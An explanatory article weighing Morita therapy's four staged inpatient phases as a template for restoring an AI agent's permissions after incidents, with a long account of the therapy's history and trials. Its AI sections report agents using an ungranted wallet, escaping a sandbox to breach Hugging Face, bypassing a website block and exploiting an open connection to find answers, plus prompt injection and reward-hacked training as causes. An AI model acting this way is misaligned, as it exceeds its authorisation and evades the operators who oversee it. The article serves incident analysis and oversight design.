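# Morita's four stages as a model for restoring an AI agent's permissions after an incident

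## What is being compared, and why?

Morita therapy is a Japanese psychotherapy for anxiety disorders. Its classic inpatient form has four stages, beginning with isolated bed rest and ending with a return to ordinary life. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. When an agent does damage or exceeds its authorisation, its operators often take away some of its tools. Later they have to decide whether to give the tools back, in what order and on what evidence. Psychiatrists in Japan lifted heavy restrictions on patients in stages for about a hundred years, and it is an open question whether their sequence could serve as a template for restoring an agent's tools.

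### Morita and his patients

Shoma Morita (1874–1938), also known as Masatake Morita, was a psychiatrist in Tokyo. He trained at Sugamo Hospital, the mental hospital of Tokyo Imperial University, where his mentor put him in charge of the inpatients' work therapy, which included weaving, wallpapering and farming. According to Wu (2024), in *Work, Self, and Society*, after leaving in 1906 he used for a time a rigorous daily schedule taken from the psychiatrist Otto Binswanger, but the treatment he had settled on by 1919 had no strict schedule and no specially designed tasks. Patients lived in Morita's house and did whatever household work needed doing. His family, especially his wife, acted as assistant therapists, according to Nakamura, Niimura and Kitanishi (2022), in *A century of Morita therapy*.

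Morita devised the treatment for a condition he called *shinkeishitsu*. *What is Morita Therapy?* (Sugg, Richards and Frost, 2020) says people with it tend to be introspective, perfectionist and self-critical, with strong desires for success and approval and equally strong fears. Morita thought their trouble grew through a loop in which a person notices an ordinary sensation or worry, the attention makes it sharper, and the sharper sensation draws more attention. *Thoughts behind Morita therapy*, an introduction to the method, gives the example of insomnia, where the harder these patients try to make themselves sleep, the less they sleep. Most of Morita's patients had come to him with a diagnosis of neurasthenia, which doctors of the time explained as nervous exhaustion. Morita held instead that they had plenty of drive but were using it to fight their own symptoms.

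The treatment began with about a week of bed rest in isolation. Light, repetitive tasks came next, then heavier work, and finally errands and social life outside the house. The therapist moved each patient to the next stage when the patient seemed ready, and a therapist had to be available around the clock. Nakamura and colleagues report that the last Japanese hospital to offer the classic form stopped in 2020.

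### Agents, permissions and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. The agent acts through tools, which are pieces of software such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment service.

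Suppose a shop runs an agent with three permissions: it can read customer records, draft refunds and pay them. A permission is a specific thing that an agent is technically allowed to do, and the shop can grant or remove each one separately. Autonomy is how far the agent may use its permissions without a person approving each action. The shop could leave all three permissions in place and let the agent pay any refund by itself, only refunds under £50, or no refund until a member of staff approves it.

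The essay makes nearly the same distinction, though it calls the first of the two "agency". An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may have a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user before acting has a lot of agency but little autonomy. Autonomy is also separate from capability, because a developer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every step. An operator can therefore restrict an agent heavily without assuming it is bad at its work.

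The distinction between removing a permission and requiring approval to use it matters most after an incident. If the refund agent has paid the wrong people, the shop can remove its payment permission and have it draft refunds for staff to pay, or keep the permission and require approval for each payment. Customers would see little difference. But the first arrangement fails only if the agent gets round the technical block, while the second fails whenever a reviewer, tired after many requests, approves one without reading it.

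An agent's technical abilities can also differ from what people have authorised it to do. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case from testing on 26 June 2026, in which a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family accessed a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment from it to complete a task. The model's written reasoning addressed whether it had permission, but justified going ahead on the ground that the wallet was public and the money "effectively abandoned".

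Operators often try to close that gap with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, but sandboxes can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's models got out of their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some failures took much less skill. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an internet connection its testers had left open by mistake to look up answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

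### Incidents in 2026

An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or went outside what it was authorised to do. The second condition covers cases where nobody was obviously hurt. In June 2026, for example, a government website blocked a request from an internal OpenAI model, which found a way past the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A definition limited to proven damage might exclude that case, even though it is useful evidence about whether to trust the agent with a web browser.

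A related term is misalignment, which Forlini explains as a model failing to follow instructions, or taking actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Misalignment is a fault in how a model behaves, and is only one possible cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes three types of cause: system-related, contextual and cognitive. Suppose a refund agent has paid the same customer forty times. The bank statement would not show which type of cause was responsible. The cause may be system-related, such as a problem in the data the developers used to train the agent. It may be contextual, such as hidden text in the customer's email instructing the agent to pay, which is known as prompt injection. Or it may be cognitive, if the agent misread "refund the order" as "refund every order".

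No complete count of incidents exists, but many have been published. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had listed 19 cases on a public disclosure page. Most dated from May or June, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. By 26 September the company had also notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The four cases added in October had all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

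Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of them undetected for months. On 5 August, Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers 24 further cases from public documents, 21 of them from the reports that Anthropic publishes alongside its models, and its compilers believe that most of the 24 occurred during real use. These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because a developer that looks harder for incidents and publishes more will appear to have more of them.

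Agents have already lost permissions after some of the incidents. OpenAI says it responded to the hospital data case and others by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Such a block is easy to justify, but it would be awkward to keep permanently because much of what people want from agents, including web research, needs the internet. Somebody will have to decide whether to lift the block and what would justify lifting it.

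### Restoration and first deployment

Restoration means giving back the permissions and autonomy that an operator withdrew from an agent because of an incident. It starts from different evidence than first deployment, when an operator widens a new agent's permissions as confidence grows. The two are similar enough, though, that an operator could easily use the same procedure for both.

At first deployment, the shop has the developer's test results for its refund agent but no record of the agent in this job. It does not know which failure to look for, so it watches for all of them. After an incident, the shop has a record, perhaps months of good service with one bad afternoon, and it needs to explain that afternoon. Another month of good service does not explain it. If hidden text in an email caused the forty payments, a month without such an email does not test whether the agent would fail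 the same way again.

The explanation also determines what has to change before the permission is restored. If the cause was a prompt injection, the likely fix is to filter the incoming mail, since a different agent in the same role might have made the same payments. If the cause was a fault from training, the model has that fault in every other job it does, so the shop's stock-ordering agent is also suspect if it runs on the same model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies the records that would help investigators distinguish such causes: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. An operator that did not keep them may never find out what happened, and would then be restoring permissions without knowing whether the cause had been fixed.

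The Hugging Face breach is a current example of how much the explanation matters. In September 2026, Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that the breach may have happened because automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training. As Forlini quotes Bengio, a scoring program that misses the cheating "pays out anyway", which makes the model more likely to cheat again. If he is right, removing the model's internet access for a time would keep it from repeating the breach during that time but would not fix the cause.

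The same worry applies to restoring access after better safeguards are in place. OpenAI once paused internal use of a model while it built new safeguards. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the episode in detail, but objected that the underlying problem remains if a model will circumvent its restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task. An operator can make restoration safer by strengthening the barriers around an agent or by correcting the agent itself, and should at least know which of the two it has done.

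Public rules offer little help so far. In a September 2026 statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard even for reporting misalignment, particularly in cases that don't look like ordinary security incidents. On 16 September it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports. The framework covers tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, and deciding when to give an agent its tools back is a further step.

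### The attraction of the comparison

Morita's sequence appears to be a procedure for restoration. His patients were adults whose troubles had interfered with their work and home lives, and the treatment aimed to return them to both. They came with a known complaint and usually a diagnosis, even if Morita thought the diagnosis was wrong.

The structure of Morita's four stages also suits an operator who has just had an incident. Heavy restriction comes first, when the operator knows least about what went wrong and has the most reason to prevent a repeat. An agent in a large company may hold hundreds of separate permissions, too many to review carefully one by one, but the company could manage three reviews, one before each move to the next stage. The work gets more demanding at each stage, so a failure at the earlier, easier work would do less harm. The refund agent might start in a sandbox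 with no real customers, then read records, then draft refunds for staff to pay, and finally pay them itself. The sequence leads back to ordinary work, which gives the operator a goal other than confining the agent permanently or scrapping it.

Restoring permissions as the agent becomes ready is also attractive, since reaching a fixed date gives the operator no evidence of readiness. But this is also where the comparison first looks strained. Wu explains that Morita took his patients' boredom with bed rest as a sign that they were ready to work, and an agent in a sandbox has no obvious equivalent.

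Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Morita's stages and the restoration of an agent's permissions, so the comparison must be judged on what is known separately about the therapy and about agents. The closest published work is *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018), which treats an AI system's misbehaviour as something like a mental disorder. It notes that decommissioning or resetting a faulty agent is not always feasible, and that treatment may preserve useful things the agent has learned. It proposes two treatments. One, modelled on behavioural therapy, retrains the agent in controlled environments so that new experiences remedy the harmful ones. The other, modelled on medication, manipulates the agent's reward signals from outside. The paper also warns that correcting one fault can produce others. Deleting harmful experiences from an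 agent's memory, for instance, may make its behaviour worse.

Both of those treatments alter the agent. Restoring permissions in stages need only change what the agent can access and how closely people watch it. Morita expected the stages themselves to change his patients, first through rest and then through work. An agent would change during the stages only if someone retrained it or let it keep a memory of what happened.

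## What happened at each of Morita's four stages?

Morita put rest first and work afterwards because of a theory about what kept his patients ill, part of which he had tried on himself. As a medical student in 1899, he was taking medicine for neurasthenia and beriberi and was close to putting off his examinations when the money from his father stopped arriving. His father had been busy with silkworms and had forgotten to send it. According to Toyoizumi (豊泉, 2004), in *A Study of "the hypochondriacal basic tone" and "the psychic interaction" in Morita Therapy*, Morita gave up the medicine, half out of spite, and studied as hard as he could. He came 25th out of 119, and the symptoms barely troubled him. He concluded that his illness had been psychological from the beginning.

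### Why rest came before work

The loop of attention and sensation explains how a symptom grows, but not why most people soon forget a bad night's sleep. Morita proposed that some people have a disposition, the "hypochondriacal basic tone", which makes them connect small discomforts with disaster and finally with death. Someone with this disposition who gets a stomach ache from overeating suspects a serious disease. Morita thought that heredity and surroundings both contributed to the disposition, and that an unusually strong desire to live well lay behind it. The treatment therefore had to train the disposition as well as break the loop.

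Morita thought patients kept the loop going by insisting that they ought to feel something other than what they felt. In his example, a person walks up to a caterpillar while still finding it disgusting, which he regarded as healthy. The trouble starts when the person tries to replace the disgust with a liking for caterpillars before going any nearer. Morita wanted his patients to learn *arugamama*, or "as it is", which meant leaving the feeling alone and doing what needed doing anyway. Sugg and colleagues explain that he held people responsible for their actions, which he thought they could control, but not for their emotions.

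Morita also drew up rules about how feelings behave, and several are relevant to the order of the stages. A feeling left alone rises, falls and disappears, so a patient can safely lie in bed and do nothing about it. A feeling grows stronger while the person concentrates on it, so Morita forbade patients to complain of their symptoms to their families. People gain courage and confidence by repeatedly trying and succeeding, so patients need work to do.

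A patient on bed rest in an empty room has little to think about except the symptom. Morita preferred patients to feel their distress completely, without distraction, and expected that they would then stop noticing it. This may seem to break the rule about concentration, but he held that distress comes from a conflict between attention and sensation. A loud noise, for example, stops irritating someone who is absorbed in it.

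He doubted that explaining all this to patients would be enough, because he thought reasoning affected behaviour only indirectly and people had to learn from what they did. Explanation alone did sometimes help, though. Chang (2011), in *Psychotherapy and Culture. Morita Therapy*, recalls seeing a psychiatrist in Seoul as a depressed teenager in the early 1940s. The psychiatrist prescribed a book that Morita's successor, Takehisa Kora, had written about the treatment, and made no second appointment. Chang read it in a few sittings and credits it with giving him hope, though he finds it hard to say how deep or lasting the effect was.

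### Whom the therapists admitted

Nearly all of Morita's inpatients were diagnosed with *shinkeishitsu*, and most came from families who could afford a month's stay. Wu lists students preparing for university, rich farmers, officials, teachers, salaried employees, small shopkeepers and educated housewives. Morita divided the condition into an ordinary form, a form with sudden attacks such as palpitations, and a form with obsessions or phobias. He also treated some depressed patients, whose illness he regarded as an impure version of *shinkeishitsu*.

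A later case retold by Chang shows how one therapist decided whether to admit a patient. A 19-year-old student had come to fear that his gaze made other people uncomfortable. The therapist, Rieko Shioji, interviewed him several times before admitting him. She had to decide whether he had a delusion, which would have pointed to psychosis. She concluded that he had a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, because the less he wanted to think about his gaze, the more he thought about it. She also saw that he was well motivated and, though withdrawn, badly wanted company and recognition. They both agreed to the admission. Her supervisor, Kenji Kitanishi, later endorsed the decision because anxiety had disabled the student and he wanted treatment.

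*Morita therapy treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a clinical guide with case histories, also considers severity, recommending inpatient care when social anxiety makes school or work difficult and suggesting outpatient treatment for milder cases. So by the time a patient began bed rest, a therapist had already identified the patient's trouble and could more or less count on their cooperation.

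### How long the stages lasted

Morita's 1928 book, quoted in LeVine's *Classic Morita Therapy* (2016), calls the stages isolation-rest therapy, light occupational therapy, heavy occupational therapy, and "complicated activity therapy in preparation for actual life". Other authors use different names. Psychotherapy Guidebook's *Morita Therapy* calls them absolute bed rest, partial bed rest, partial work and full work, but "partial bed rest" makes the light-work stage sound more restful than it was.

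Most accounts give about a week for bed rest, but they differ on the later stages. LeVine, who has practised the residential form in Australia, says each stage traditionally took five to seven days, which would make three or four weeks in total. *A Qualitative Study on the Recovery Process and Its Associated Factors* (Tanii, Kubota and colleagues, 2023) gives 40 days for Morita's original course. Psychotherapy Guidebook gives up to a few weeks for each stage after the first. The most exact figures come from the 2023 study, which recorded how long 19 patients spent in each stage at the Jikei University hospital, where the usual course had grown to about three months. These patients had depression or bipolar disorder, so they were not typical of the people Morita treated.

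| Stage | Traditional form (days) | LeVine's centre (days) | Jikei, usual (days) | Jikei, 19 patients (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and bed rest | 5–7 | 5–7 | 7 | 7–10 |
| Light work | 5–7 | 2–5 | 5 | 5–7 |
| Heavy work | 5–7 | 2–5 | about 60 | 16–147 |
| Preparation for ordinary life | 5–7 | 2–5 | 7–30 | 0–38 |

Sugg and colleagues write that the therapist judged readiness for the next stage by considering whether the patient could take on more demanding activities, was paying more attention to action than to the loop of symptoms, and had noticed that feelings come and go by themselves. None of these is a measurement, and Nakamura and colleagues report that Morita, Kora and another early follower, Tomonori Suzuki, relied on their own judgment to decide whether patients had improved.

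At Jikei, patients seem to have moved through the first two stages mostly on a fixed schedule. Eighteen of the 19 patients spent exactly seven days in bed and five in light work. The psychiatrist extended these stages to ten and seven days for the other patient because of low motivation and a general feeling of being unwell. Time in heavy work varied much more, with the longest stay about nine times the shortest. Five patients left without doing the fourth stage because money or the length of their leave from work had limited their stay from the outset. The order of the stages therefore varied much less than their length, and practical limits could end a patient's stay regardless of readiness.

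### Isolation and bed rest

Morita let patients get up for almost nothing except meals and the toilet. He banned visitors, conversation, reading, smoking and anything else that might take their minds off themselves. At her own centre, LeVine also bans telephones, music, television, writing materials and meditation instruction, and she withholds or reduces most psychiatric medication. Jikei's patients, by contrast, were taking antidepressants, and none of the 19 changed their medication during the week in bed.

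Suzuki had been a patient himself in 1927, at 17, after three years of insomnia, stomach trouble and a fear of stuttering. Morita put him in a small, damp, dark room next to the house, with a spider's web hanging from the ceiling. Suzuki wondered whether the room was a test. For seven days he hardly saw Morita, and his only contact was with another patient, who brought his food.

This week was meant to change the patient, but it also gave the body a rest and helped with diagnosis, because the therapist could observe the patient's state of mind while there was little to disturb it. If the theory was right about a patient, the patient would arrive relieved, then roughly in order become distressed, grow bored and want to get up and do something, at which point the stage could end.

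Kora's best-known patient, a 33-year-old man whose diary Chang excerpts, began much like this. He had severe social anxiety and could hardly talk even to his family. After a 17-hour journey from the island of Sado to Tokyo, he went to bed relieved, but by the second day he was anxious and wondered whether coming had been a mistake. Kora told him the anxiety was a good sign because it meant he was engaging with his neurosis. On the seventh day he was overjoyed to hear that he could get up in the morning.

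LeVine usually sees distress increase between the third and fifth days. One patient called for her on the third night, frightened by memories of childhood abuse. She sat with him, mostly in silence, and told him he was safe and could feel whatever he felt. After about twenty minutes he was drifting off to sleep. She did not cut the stage short or try to talk him out of the fear. By the fifth day, she says, patients start to notice things outside themselves, such as the raven that calls just before breakfast.

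Other patients did not follow the pattern. Suzuki's mind wandered for three or four days, but he felt unexpectedly calm and showed little of the anguish that the theory predicted. One of the Jikei patients was bored by about the fifth day and wanted to move, as expected, but on the last day he became anxious again about the work and the people he would meet in the morning. Three of the 19 scored worse for depression after bed rest than on admission, though all three scored better at discharge than on admission. As a group, these three were less likely to describe a growing desire for activity. Since only one patient stayed in bed longer than seven days, at least two of the three must have moved on after the standard week. A therapist could apparently send a patient on to light work without clear evidence of the change that bed rest was supposed to produce.

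### Light work, the diary and silence about symptoms

The second stage was still a form of isolation. According to Toyoizumi's summary of Morita's book, Morita continued to ban conversation and amusements. He now limited time in bed to seven or eight hours, and patients had to go outdoors during the day and could not rest in their rooms. After a week in which all activity was forbidden, they now had to keep busy with work such as knitting, tending pets or a little gardening. LeVine tells patients to move slowly for the first few days because their muscles have weakened.

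Jikei relaxed the isolation. Patients watched others work, made pottery, carved wood, and began consulting their therapists two or three times a week.

In this stage patients started to keep a diary. They wrote in it after supper, and the therapist read it and returned it with comments. At Jikei they recorded what they had done that day and how they were living. The diary gave the therapist evidence of the patient's physical and mental state at a time when the two spoke little. Patients may not always have waited until this stage to start, since the diary of Kora's patient has entries from his first day in bed, though he may have filled those in later.

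In the comments, the therapist followed a practice called *fumon*, or non-inquiry, and did not take up complaints about symptoms or look for their causes. Morita thought that the more minutely patients described their suffering, the more closely they attended to it, and that they then also resented other people for not being sympathetic enough. Sugg and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes that a walk improved his mood. The therapist might reply that feelings come and go, and ask what he noticed outside. A cognitive behavioural therapist would probably want to examine how the walk had affected his mood, but a Morita therapist deliberately avoids doing so.

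The same attitude applied to reports of improvement. On his third day of light work, Shioji's student was so afraid of not fitting in that he thought of leaving. He decided to stay, became talkative and rather superior, and made an appointment to tell her that he seemed to be getting better. She replied that he would have downs as well as ups, and that it would be best to carry on steadily through both. Reporting that he felt better did not move him to the next stage any sooner.

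### Heavy work

Morita used heavy work to build patients' endurance and confidence. They cleaned, gardened and did other jobs that used the whole body, whether or not they felt anxious. Morita also wanted them to stop judging tasks as worthy or unworthy of them and to learn that they could do most things if they tried. He did not allow books or trips outside the house until the final stage.

Morita had discovered more or less by accident that housework was useful. In 1919 he invited the head nurse of Sugamo Hospital, who had long suffered from neurasthenia, to stay upstairs at his house as a rest cure. She helped with the cleaning, and in a little over a month she was well enough to return to work. He took in ten patients as lodgers that year. They had to find their own work, and he criticised other work programmes of the time as mechanical and artificial.

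A patient can do a set exercise correctly without thinking about whether it is useful. The clinical guide mentions inpatients assigned to water the plants who kept watering them in the rain. A patient who has to find the work must also judge whether it needs doing. Kora's patient had to do this on his thirty-first night, when a storm drove rain through a hole in the wall of his room. He plugged the hole with a towel. When the wind changed and water came in through the window, he moved the straw mat out of the way and mopped until half past five in the morning. After breakfast he cleared up the yard until one o'clock, thinking it was about eleven. At that evening's meeting, Kora praised this unscheduled work as proof that people can work freely when they adapt to what happens.

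Jikei kept some of this freedom in a hospital ward. Patients chose which daily tasks to take on, worked with other patients, and later in the stage took responsibility for part of the ward's work. The therapists therefore watched how patients dealt with colleagues and time limits, as well as whether they finished the job. One man realised that he had been trying so hard to manage everybody smoothly that he had become the odd one out.

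### Preparation for ordinary life

In the fourth stage, Morita let patients read and go out on errands. They had to practise adapting to changes around them and letting go of even the interests and routines they had grown attached to during treatment. At Jikei, patients planned for life after discharge and could spend nights at home. Some travelled to work or school each day and slept in the ward.

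Kora's patient shows that the boundary was not always sharp. On day 17 he went into central Tokyo for the first time and had anxiety attacks, which he later put down to wanting to be like other people. On day 28 he went to a temple festival with Kora's family and other patients. He was anxious when he heard they were going by streetcar, but once on board he found himself looking out of the windows. On day 35, his last day, he was still building a cabinet when Kora took him away from it for dinner at a restaurant in Tokyo's crowded Shinjuku district. He wrote that a month earlier he would have run out of the place. He also felt that something was missing, as if he had cut off part of his mind and left it somewhere.

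Before discharging him, Kora had therefore seen him in the kind of situation he feared, though only for one evening and in company. In Morita's therapy, a good result meant that the patient did what he had set out to do, with or without the symptom. In the clinical guide's example, a shopping trip is a success if the patient bought what he needed.

### A student's three months

The guide's main inpatient case is Mr. A, a 21-year-old university student, with some details altered for privacy. After several of his friends died one after another, he began to wash his hands or scatter salt, a Japanese purification ritual, whenever he saw someone in mourning clothes or heard a word connected with death. Eventually he could hardly leave his room alone, and he moved back in with his family. He asked his relatives to join in the ritual and refused to eat with anyone but his mother. He entered the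 hospital voluntarily after his psychiatrist recommended inpatient treatment.

Mr. A's published diary begins when he got out of bed. In the first week he had to observe the other patients at work, and he wrote that he followed them "like a puppy dog", close to tears. The therapist answered that sticking to the assignment showed a desire to improve. In the second week he went to a supermarket for detergent, trying not to look at anything in case he saw somebody in mourning. The therapist asked whether he had managed to buy the detergent. Morita would have saved an errand outside the hospital for the last stage.

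He was also put in charge of animals, and complained about the amount of work. The therapist pointed out that he seemed to take the work seriously despite his complaints. He helped train the clinic's racing pigeons by carrying them to distant places and releasing them, which took him further and further from the building. In the fifth week one of his tropical fish died. He was gloomy, but wrote that he was thinking more about planning his project than about being sad.

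In the sixth week another patient brought in an injured crow, and Mr. A was overcome by fear. He slept all day and wondered whether to leave the hospital. As far as the guide records, the therapist did not send him back to bed rest or take the animals away from him. The therapist wrote that he should train himself to carry out his tasks without letting his moods control him. The next day he still didn't know what to do with himself, but he no longer felt like running away. He stayed and kept working while still anxious.

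By the tenth week he could travel to his university and back alone without scattering salt. He and the staff drew up a plan for after discharge, and he left about three months after admission. He graduated the following year, and the guide reports no relapse.

### Was there a way back?

Morita does not appear to have had a rule for returning a patient to an earlier stage. Mr. A's sixth week is the kind of moment when such a rule would apply, and an operator restoring an agent's permissions would certainly want one. The contents list of Morita (1998), *Morita Therapy and the True Nature of Anxiety-Based Disorders (Shinkeishitsu)*, the English translation of his 1928 book, has a heading for each stage but none for going back to an earlier one. A contents list is weak evidence, but Toyoizumi's summary of the same book covers the bans and aims of every stage and gives no such rule either. LeVine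 and Sugg et al. also describe movement in one direction only. There is no sign that Morita's successors later added a formal rule for going back.

Therapists could also respond to a setback by keeping the patient longer in a stage, as the Jikei psychiatrist did, but they usually told the patient to carry on. Sometimes a patient found easier work without leaving the stage. One man at Jikei, too depressed to want to work, decided for himself to reduce his responsibilities by letting others lead the plant group and doing jobs he could manage however low he felt. His mood lifted gradually as he worked.

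Morita's theory helps to explain why nobody wrote a rule for returning patients to an earlier stage after a setback. Therapists expected anxiety to come back and wanted patients to act in spite of it, so they did not treat panic in the street as a failure. Sending a patient back to bed would have taught him that anxiety was a good reason to stop. Therapists also had little reason to fear that a setback would hurt anybody else. On Mr. A's bad day, for example, he slept when he should have been looking after the animals.

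Some therapists may still have repeated bed rest when they thought a patient needed it. Published cases are mostly successes, and a short case report could easily leave out a setback. If therapists did send patients back, they did so at their own discretion, with no published standard for when to do it or how far back to go.

Patients could also return after discharge. Tanii and colleagues excluded readmitted patients from their study, which suggests that readmission was at least possible in practice at Jikei, though they do not say whether such patients began again in bed. Morita held a monthly meeting where current and former inpatients described their experiences and he gave advice. Many kept attending after discharge, and work was among the subjects they discussed most.

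## Does staged return after restriction help patients?

Many of Morita's patients improved, according to their therapists, but the four stages may not have been the reason. The patients also had weeks of a therapist's attention, regular hours, company and time away from home. An operator who wants to use the stages for an agent has more reason to ask whether the staging itself helps than whether the whole therapy does, because the agent would go through the stages without most of the therapy.

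No published trial appears to have tested whether the stages themselves help patients. Researchers have compared Morita therapy with drugs, or added it to drugs or ordinary care, but patients in those trials got the stages together with the rest of the treatment. To test the stages separately, researchers would have to give two groups of patients the same therapists, diary, work and length of stay, and take only one group through the stages in order. The other group might skip bed rest, or choose any activity from the first day.

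### Trials of the whole therapy

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked for every randomised trial of Morita therapy in anxiety disorders, the modern diagnoses closest to *shinkeishitsu*. Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, so their results are less likely to reflect differences between the patients. Cochrane's 2015 review, *Morita therapy for anxiety disorders in adults*, reports seven small trials, all Chinese, with 449 participants in total. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality and could not conclude whether the therapy works.

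The most favourable result came from two trials with 75 people who had social phobia. Those who had Morita therapy were 1.85 times as likely to do well overall as those who took drugs, with a plausible range from 1.27 to 2.69. But they were outpatients, so they did not have a week of bed rest in hospital. Four other trials, with 288 inpatients, tested adding Morita therapy to drugs. Three of these had no results for the patients' overall state and the fourth had incomplete ones, so there is no usable evidence on overall improvement from the trials most likely to have included bed rest.

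The trials also give little information about harm. Cochrane found no description of adverse effects in the social phobia trials. In two of the inpatient trials, patients given Morita therapy were 1.76 times as likely to drop out, but the plausible range ran from 0.47 to 6.67, so adding the therapy might have roughly halved the number of dropouts or increased it more than sixfold. A week of isolation could well drive some patients away, but these trials were too small to detect it.

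The reviewers' search ended in December 2014, and a newer systematic review, *Effects of Morita therapy for anxiety disorders*, appeared in April 2026. Combining more trials can improve the estimate of how well the therapy works, but it can isolate the effect of the stages only if some of the trials varied them.

More trials have tested Morita therapy in schizophrenia, although Morita did not devise it for that condition. Cochrane's *Morita therapy for schizophrenia* covers 12 trials with 1,123 people. The reviewers judged the trials to be of medium to poor quality and called the treatment experimental. Comparing the trials with one another would not show what the stages contributed, because the trials differed in treatment length and in other ways as well as in the number of stages.

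Two of the 12 are more informative because they compared Morita therapy with a rehabilitation programme. Among 278 patients, those who had Morita therapy scored about seven points lower on a scale of psychiatric symptoms and functioned better socially. The rehabilitation patients presumably had organised activities too, so simply having something to do is a less likely explanation for the difference. The difference could still have come from the diary, the staff or some other part of the therapy.

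More recent Chinese trials have added a modified inpatient form of the therapy to standard treatment. Zhao, Zhao and Song (2024), in *Effectiveness of modified Morita therapy*, randomly assigned 84 long-stay patients with schizophrenia to usual care with or without eight weeks of the therapy. At the end, the Morita group averaged 37.1 points on a symptom scale that starts at 30, compared with 42.7 for the usual-care group, and had higher self-esteem and life satisfaction. These patients were already in remission, so the results apply more to living with a stable illness than to recovering from an acute one. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of modified Morita therapy on psychiatric symptoms and social functions*, used the same design for six months with 72 older men who had schizophrenia.

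*Effect of Sertraline Tablets combined with relative bed rest Morita therapy* (Lai, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 60 depressed adolescents who had been harming themselves. Half took the antidepressant sertraline, and the other half took sertraline and had Morita therapy with "relative" bed rest. The second group had lower scores for self-injury and depression after two, four and six weeks. But the first group had no Morita therapy, so the trial does not show whether the bed rest itself contributed to the lower scores.

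In *Modified Morita Therapy for Treating Hospitalized Patients with Depression* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2025), patients stayed in bed for at least 12 hours a day during the first week and went to lectures on Morita's theory. They then had two weeks of light activities such as puzzles, reading and sand painting, two weeks of exercise and games, and a week of social training. The order resembles Morita's original, but the early reading and set activities depart from it.

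Shen and colleagues used hospital records to compare 29 patients who had received Morita therapy with 29 who had received only standard treatment, matched on age, sex, severity and length of illness. Average depression scores fell from 28.8 to 7.6 in the Morita group and from 28.4 to 11.1 in the other. Because this was not a randomised trial, the groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how willing patients were to join in. If the result is right, patients can do well in a staged programme without strict isolation, though they might have done equally well without the stages.

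### The British pilot

Until recently, the evidence for Morita therapy came mostly from Japanese case studies. In *Morita therapy for depression and anxiety (Morita Trial)*, Sugg, Richards and Frost (2016) mention a review of 49 such studies and four partly experimental ones, and set out a plan for a British trial. They reported the results two years later.

*Morita Therapy for depression and anxiety (Morita Trial)* (Sugg, Richards and Frost, 2018) reports a pilot trial, meant to find out whether a full-sized trial would be practical. The trial recruited 68 people with major depression in Devon. All continued their usual treatment, and half also had eight to twelve weekly sessions with a Morita therapist. Four months after the start, 66.7% of the Morita group had recovered, compared with 30.0% of the others. Recovery meant scoring below 10 on a standard depression questionnaire, and the average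 score at the start was 16.8.

That is a large difference, and an independent computer system had assigned the patients to their groups. But the trial gave the Morita group up to twelve hours with a therapist that the others did not get. The patients also knew which treatment they were having and rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference could have come from attention or hope. The researchers calculated that a full trial would need 133 people in each group.

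The therapists kept the four phases, leading patients from rest into increasing activity. But the patients lived at home and came in once a week, so the trial did not test isolated bed rest. It also cannot show whether the phases mattered, because everyone in the Morita group went through them.

The team kept the four phases more for clarity than because of proof that they worked. Sugg, Richards and Frost (2017), in *Optimising the acceptability and feasibility of novel complex interventions*, interviewed several therapists and ten people who had experienced depression before settling on a protocol. Some were puzzled about how to combine rest with action. One woman wondered who would clean out the fish tank and cook dinner while she was resting. The researchers decided to structure the treatment around the four phases and give therapists detailed guidance. Stages may be useful simply because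 people know what to do next, even if the order has no effect. Morita therapists already practise both with and without the four phases, so a trial comparing the two should be possible.

### Nineteen inpatients, stage by stage

The most detailed data on separate stages come from the Jikei inpatients with depression or bipolar disorder. Tanii and colleagues enrolled 24 patients, and 19 completed both the treatment and the questionnaires. The patients rated their own depression on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, and the researchers recorded the average score at the end of each stage.

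| Time of rating | Average score | Average length of the stage just finished (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 25.5 | – |
| End of bed rest | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| End of light work | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| End of heavy work | 6.2 | 68.9 |
| Discharge | 5.6 | 13.4 |

The average score fell by about 7.5 points during one week of bed rest and by about 7.7 during nearly ten weeks of heavy work. At first sight, scores fell fastest during bed rest and only slightly more slowly during light work. The patients had been ill for an average of eight years and none changed medication during the week of bed rest, so it is unlikely that so many recovered that week by coincidence.

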